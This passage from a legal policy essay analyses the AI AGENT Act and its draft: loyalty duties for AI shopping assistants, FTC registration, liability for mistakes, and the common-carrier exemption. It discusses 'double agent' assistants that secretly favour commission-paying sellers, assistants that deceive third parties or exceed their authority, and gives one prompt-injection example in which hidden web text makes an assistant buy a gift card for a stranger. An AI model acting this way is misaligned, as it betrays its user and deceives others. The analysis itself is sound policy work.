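Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft does not give them a right to sue. Another bill in the same package gives that right to survivors of AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) from Warner's office. The AI AGENT Act would override state law only where the two are inconsistent, so a user could still argue in a state court that the provider was her agent.

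### A platform that is also an assistant

The draft's definition of an online provider includes companies that offer "artificial intelligence services" to consumers. A company whose assistant has more than 50 million American customers could therefore count as a large platform. The company would also be an assistant provider, with both sets of duties, whenever its assistant acted for a user on another company's large platform.

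ChatGPT very likely has enough American users to be covered, although a court might not count people on the free plan as "customers or subscribers". OpenAI would have to let a competitor's assistant into a user's ChatGPT account, for instance to change her privacy settings. It would also have to make sure ChatGPT acted loyally when shopping for her on Amazon. These duties could conflict if the competitor's assistant had poor security, since loyalty to the user would favour keeping it out. The draft deals with this by letting platforms set reasonable security standards.

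S. 5051 as introduced keeps the draft's main structure. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the same right to delegate, nondiscriminatory access, duties that users cannot waive, and FTC registration. It is less certain that AI services still count as platforms. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), shows that the bill cites the same outside statutes that the draft used to define artificial intelligence and electronic commerce. Much of the definitions section therefore probably survived, but these citations do not show how the bill defines an online provider. Warner's office says only that the bill covers "certain large online platforms".

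Warner is the bill's only listed sponsor. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Davis Wright Tremaine reported in July that it was pending there, and there has been no sign of progress since. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Can anyone check loyalty?

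Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, likes the aim of the June draft but doubts the technology is ready. Her article *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026) compares the right to delegate with a 1996 American rule that let people keep their telephone number when they switched carriers. The loyalty duties are meant to stop platforms from deploying what she calls "double agents", assistants that seem to help the user while working for the platform. Amazon, for example, would have to make Alexa act in the interests of any customer who chose to use it.

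Goodman thinks a reliable record of what an assistant did and why might expose a double agent, but she argues that reliable explanations of an AI system's reasoning do not yet exist. When several assistants deal with each other, investigators may also be unable to trace a bad result to the assistant that caused it. She wants Congress to support the development of auditing methods and standards.

Fuller records would be a simpler solution to part of this problem. The draft requires records of an assistant's actions, and Congress could also require records of the offers it saw and any payments its provider received. If those records showed that an assistant saw offers at $425 and $450 and bought at $450, and that its provider received a commission from that seller, the FTC would have a strong case without anyone explaining how the model reached its choice. The records would not help if the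 assistant never looked for the cheaper offer.

Goodman's other main doubt is about how an assistant learns what its user wants. Someone who buys expensive coffee may like the taste, care about how farmers are paid or want to impress guests. She warns that an honest wrong guess could be hard to distinguish from self-preferencing.

That is true of one purchase, but a regulator with records of many could look for a pattern. Suppose two shops sell the same coffee at the same price, and only one pays the provider a commission. If the assistant chooses the shop that pays in 900 of 1,000 purchases, honest mistakes about users' tastes are unlikely to explain it. The provider might still have an innocent explanation, such as faster delivery, and the FTC could check it against the records. An individual user could not do this, which is a good reason to give the job to an agency.

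But Goodman also questions the agency's independence. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the FTC's commissioners. An assistant would need registration to use the official interfaces, so an administration could pressure a provider by threatening to deregister it. Goodman considers registration the provision most likely to depend on more independence than the FTC has. Private certifiers would be only a partial safeguard, because the FTC would decide which ones to recognise. A right to challenge deregistration in court before it took effect would protect providers better.

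### Who pays for a mistake

Davis Wright Tremaine finds a larger gap in the bill's treatment of liability. The bill gives assistants access to shops and banks but does not determine when an assistant's act legally binds the user. It also does not allocate losses among the user, seller, platform and provider when an assistant exceeds its authority. The firm's example is a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets one that costs much more than she expected.

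An attacker can also cause the loss through prompt injection, by planting text that a model mistakes for an instruction. Suppose hidden text on a web page makes an assistant buy a $400 gift card and send the code to a stranger. The user didn't ask for the gift card, but the shop has already supplied it. The provider may have taken reasonable precautions, and the platform may have admitted the assistant only because the law required it to. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. But the user gave the assistant her credit card and permission to buy things, so the shop could argue that the purchase was authorised.

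The June draft assigns the problem to a working group of nine federal agencies, which would propose ways to prevent harm to businesses and the government from fraud, misuse and "genuine mistake". The assignment does not mention harm to users. Congress could at least set a default rule. The provider seems the best party to bear the first loss from a prompt injection, because it can improve the software and spread the cost over many users. It could then recover the loss from a platform that had failed to remove an attack it knew about.

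Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has proposed a different rule for more serious incidents, such as hacking that shuts down a bank or a hospital's emergency room. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that in September he announced plans for a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. His rule would not help with the New York hotel, where probably nobody was reckless. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, encouraged senators to adopt strict liability for developers, which would apply even if the company had been careful.

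### One coffee machine, three layers

Suppose a user asks an assistant to buy a particular coffee machine for under $300. The assistant is offered by a start-up and runs on a model whose developer also has its own shopping assistant. A large marketplace sells the machine for $240 with free delivery. A smaller shop sells it for $225 but charges $30 for delivery, so the marketplace is $15 cheaper.

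At the model layer, the start-up sends the request to the developer's model. Under Ramzanali and Rajan's neutrality proposal, the developer would owe the start-up equal access and could not unreasonably give it a slower or worse model than the developer's own shopping assistant gets. At the assistant layer, the start-up owes the user loyalty and care, so it should ignore commissions, include delivery in its comparison and keep her $300 limit from sellers. At the platform layer, the marketplace must admit the assistant on the same terms as the user. It owes her no loyalty, so it may advertise its own brand of coffee machine to the assistant as long as it is honest.

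If the assistant buys from the smaller shop for $255, the user has lost $15, but the cause could lie in any layer.

| Why she paid $15 more | Duty involved | Who owes it to whom | Does the duty exist now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer gave the start-up an older model, which missed the delivery charge | Equal access | Developer to start-up | No general duty; the neutrality proposal would create one |
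| The smaller shop paid the start-up a commission | Loyalty | Start-up to user | Only if a court finds a fiduciary relationship; the AI AGENT Act would create one |
| The start-up set the assistant to compare prices without delivery | Care | Start-up to user | Possibly, depending on the contract and how courts classify the start-up |
| The marketplace blocked the assistant | Equal access | Marketplace to user | No general duty; the AI AGENT Act would create one |

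The user cannot tell from her receipt which of these cases occurred. The start-up's records would show whether the assistant had reached the marketplace, but they might not show that the developer's own assistant was using a better model. The start-up would need that information from the developer to enforce its right to equal access.

The draft's limit on passing authority to another company could also impose a duty of loyalty on the model's developer. The start-up sends its user's task to an AI system that the developer operates. If this transfers authority, the user must specifically agree, and the developer must accept the same duties to her as the start-up. The start-up could reply that it only buys text from the developer and makes the user's purchase itself, but that reply is weak if the model chooses the shop and the start-up's software carries out the choice. A start-up that ran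 an openly released model on its own computers would avoid the question, because no other company would operate the system.

A developer could then owe equal treatment to every start-up and loyalty to every start-up's users. These duties are compatible as long as the developer doesn't profit from favouring one buyer over another.

### Serving everyone and refusing some requests

A duty to serve everyone can cover the person without covering every task, which leaves room to refuse dangerous requests. A barrister must take the case of an alleged murderer but may not help him hide the body. A provider could similarly accept every adult as a user while refusing to help any of them plan a burglary. The refusal is neutral if the provider would refuse anyone who made the same request.

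This does not end disputes about lawful work that the person doing it considers harmful. In 2023 some English barristers joined other lawyers in declaring that they would not act for new fossil fuel projects, despite the cab-rank rule. A provider's staff may similarly object to serving a client. An access law should specify whether a provider can refuse lawful tasks, because a general exception for harm would let each provider exclude whatever it disapproved of.

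The AI AGENT Act draft deals mainly with security. It requires a platform to file its privacy and security standards with the FTC, which must publish them. A platform that denies an assistant access under these standards must report the reason to the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem. The draft sets this period at 14 days, with the number in brackets to mark it as provisional. The platform can keep the assistant out during that period, and the provider can appeal to the FTC.

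This order suits real attacks because a platform can act at once and justify itself later. The Hugging Face incident involved about 700 AI agents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and a platform could not wait for a hearing during a similar incident. But the draft sets no deadline for the FTC to decide an appeal. A marketplace with its own assistant could use a weak security complaint to keep a competitor out through the Christmas season, even if it lost the appeal in February. A short deadline, with compensation for refusals made in bad faith, would reduce the incentive to do this.

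### Immunity and advice

Companies that carry messages usually want immunity for the messages' contents, while advisers are liable for careless advice. A provider with both roles might claim a conduit's immunity for everything its assistant writes, arguing that it has to serve everyone.

English barristers once made a similar argument. For much of the twentieth century, clients could not sue them for negligent work in court. Judges justified this partly by the cab-rank rule, reasoning that barristers could not choose their clients and so needed protection from unreasonable ones. The House of Lords ended the immunity in 2000, in *Arthur J S Hall v Simons*. Barristers went on accepting clients under the same rule, so a duty to serve everyone can coexist with liability for negligence.

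Treating an assistant's activities separately solves most of the problem. If an assistant sends a dictated letter unchanged, its provider could have a conduit's immunity for the letter, but not for the assistant's advice about whether to send it. In other cases, the assistant relays information and gives advice at the same time, as when it recommends a jacket and repeats the seller's false claim that the jacket is waterproof. The provider should be liable if a careful adviser would have noticed the problem, for instance because half of the reviewers said their shirts got wet, but it should not have to guarantee every seller's description.

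The draft does not mention Section 230, which could complicate this in the United States because it protects online services from many claims over information that others provide. A provider that recommended the jacket for a commission might argue that the user was really suing over the seller's text. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), an appeals court let a woman sue Yahoo over a broken promise to remove fake profiles of her, because her claim rested on the promise and not on Yahoo's role as a publisher. A claim for disloyalty could similarly rest on the provider's own duty, though a statute that expressly excluded Section 230 would be safer for users.

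### Loyalty and everybody else

A user who can't decide where to eat might have her assistant book tables at five restaurants and cancel four of the bookings an hour before dinner. The assistant has been loyal to her, but four restaurants have each lost a booking. One person doing this is a nuisance, but if a million assistants do it, restaurants may have to demand deposits from everyone.

The draft's list of duties forbids foreseeable harm to the user but does not mention harm to others. Platforms would have some protection, because they could limit the number of requests and exclude assistants that repeatedly facilitate fraud. Those measures would do little to help a guest who finds every restaurant full. Request limits also apply to one platform at a time, so they would not stop an assistant that booked each table through a different site.

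Older fiduciary rules limit what a loyal agent may do to outsiders. A barrister may not mislead the judge, even to help her client, and an agent who deceives a third party is personally liable. A shopping assistant should have a similar duty when it bargains. It may keep its user's budget secret, but it should not invent a lower offer from another shop to win a discount. Florida's transaction brokers must already deal honestly and fairly, and Congress could add the same words to the assistant's duties.

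Honesty would not prevent the five bookings, since the user might still be undecided. A restaurant or booking site could set a rule for every customer, such as a limit on overlapping reservations or a small cancellation fee. An assistant admitted on the same terms as its user would have to follow that rule too.

### The carrier exemption

Classifying a provider as a common carrier could make its duty of loyalty harder to enforce. The FTC Act exempts common carriers that are subject to other federal laws, including the Communications Act. If Congress classified assistant providers as common carriers under the Communications Act, the FTC could lose its power over deceptive recommendations unless Congress preserved it.

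In 2014 the FTC sued AT&T for slowing the mobile data of customers who had paid for unlimited plans. AT&T argued that the exemption barred the FTC from regulating any part of its business because it was a common carrier for telephone calls. Three appeals court judges agreed in 2016, but a larger panel of the same court held in 2018 that the exemption covers only a company's activities as a carrier.

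The AI AGENT Act draft avoids the problem by requiring the FTC to enforce the Act against common carriers despite the exemption. A telephone company that offered a shopping assistant would therefore have the same duties as Amazon or OpenAI. S. 5051 probably keeps this clause. The Senate's record shows that the bill still cites both the exemption and the opening section of the Communications Act, and the draft cited the two together only in this clause. The clause's heading also mentions nonprofit organisations, but the draft's text does not expressly allow the FTC to enforce the Act against them.

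The override applies only to the AI AGENT Act. If a later law made assistants common carriers, the FTC could still punish a carrier for breaking the Act's duty of loyalty, but might not be able to use its general powers to punish deceptive advertising of the same service. Congress could avoid this by requiring equal access without calling providers common carriers, as Warner's draft does for platforms.
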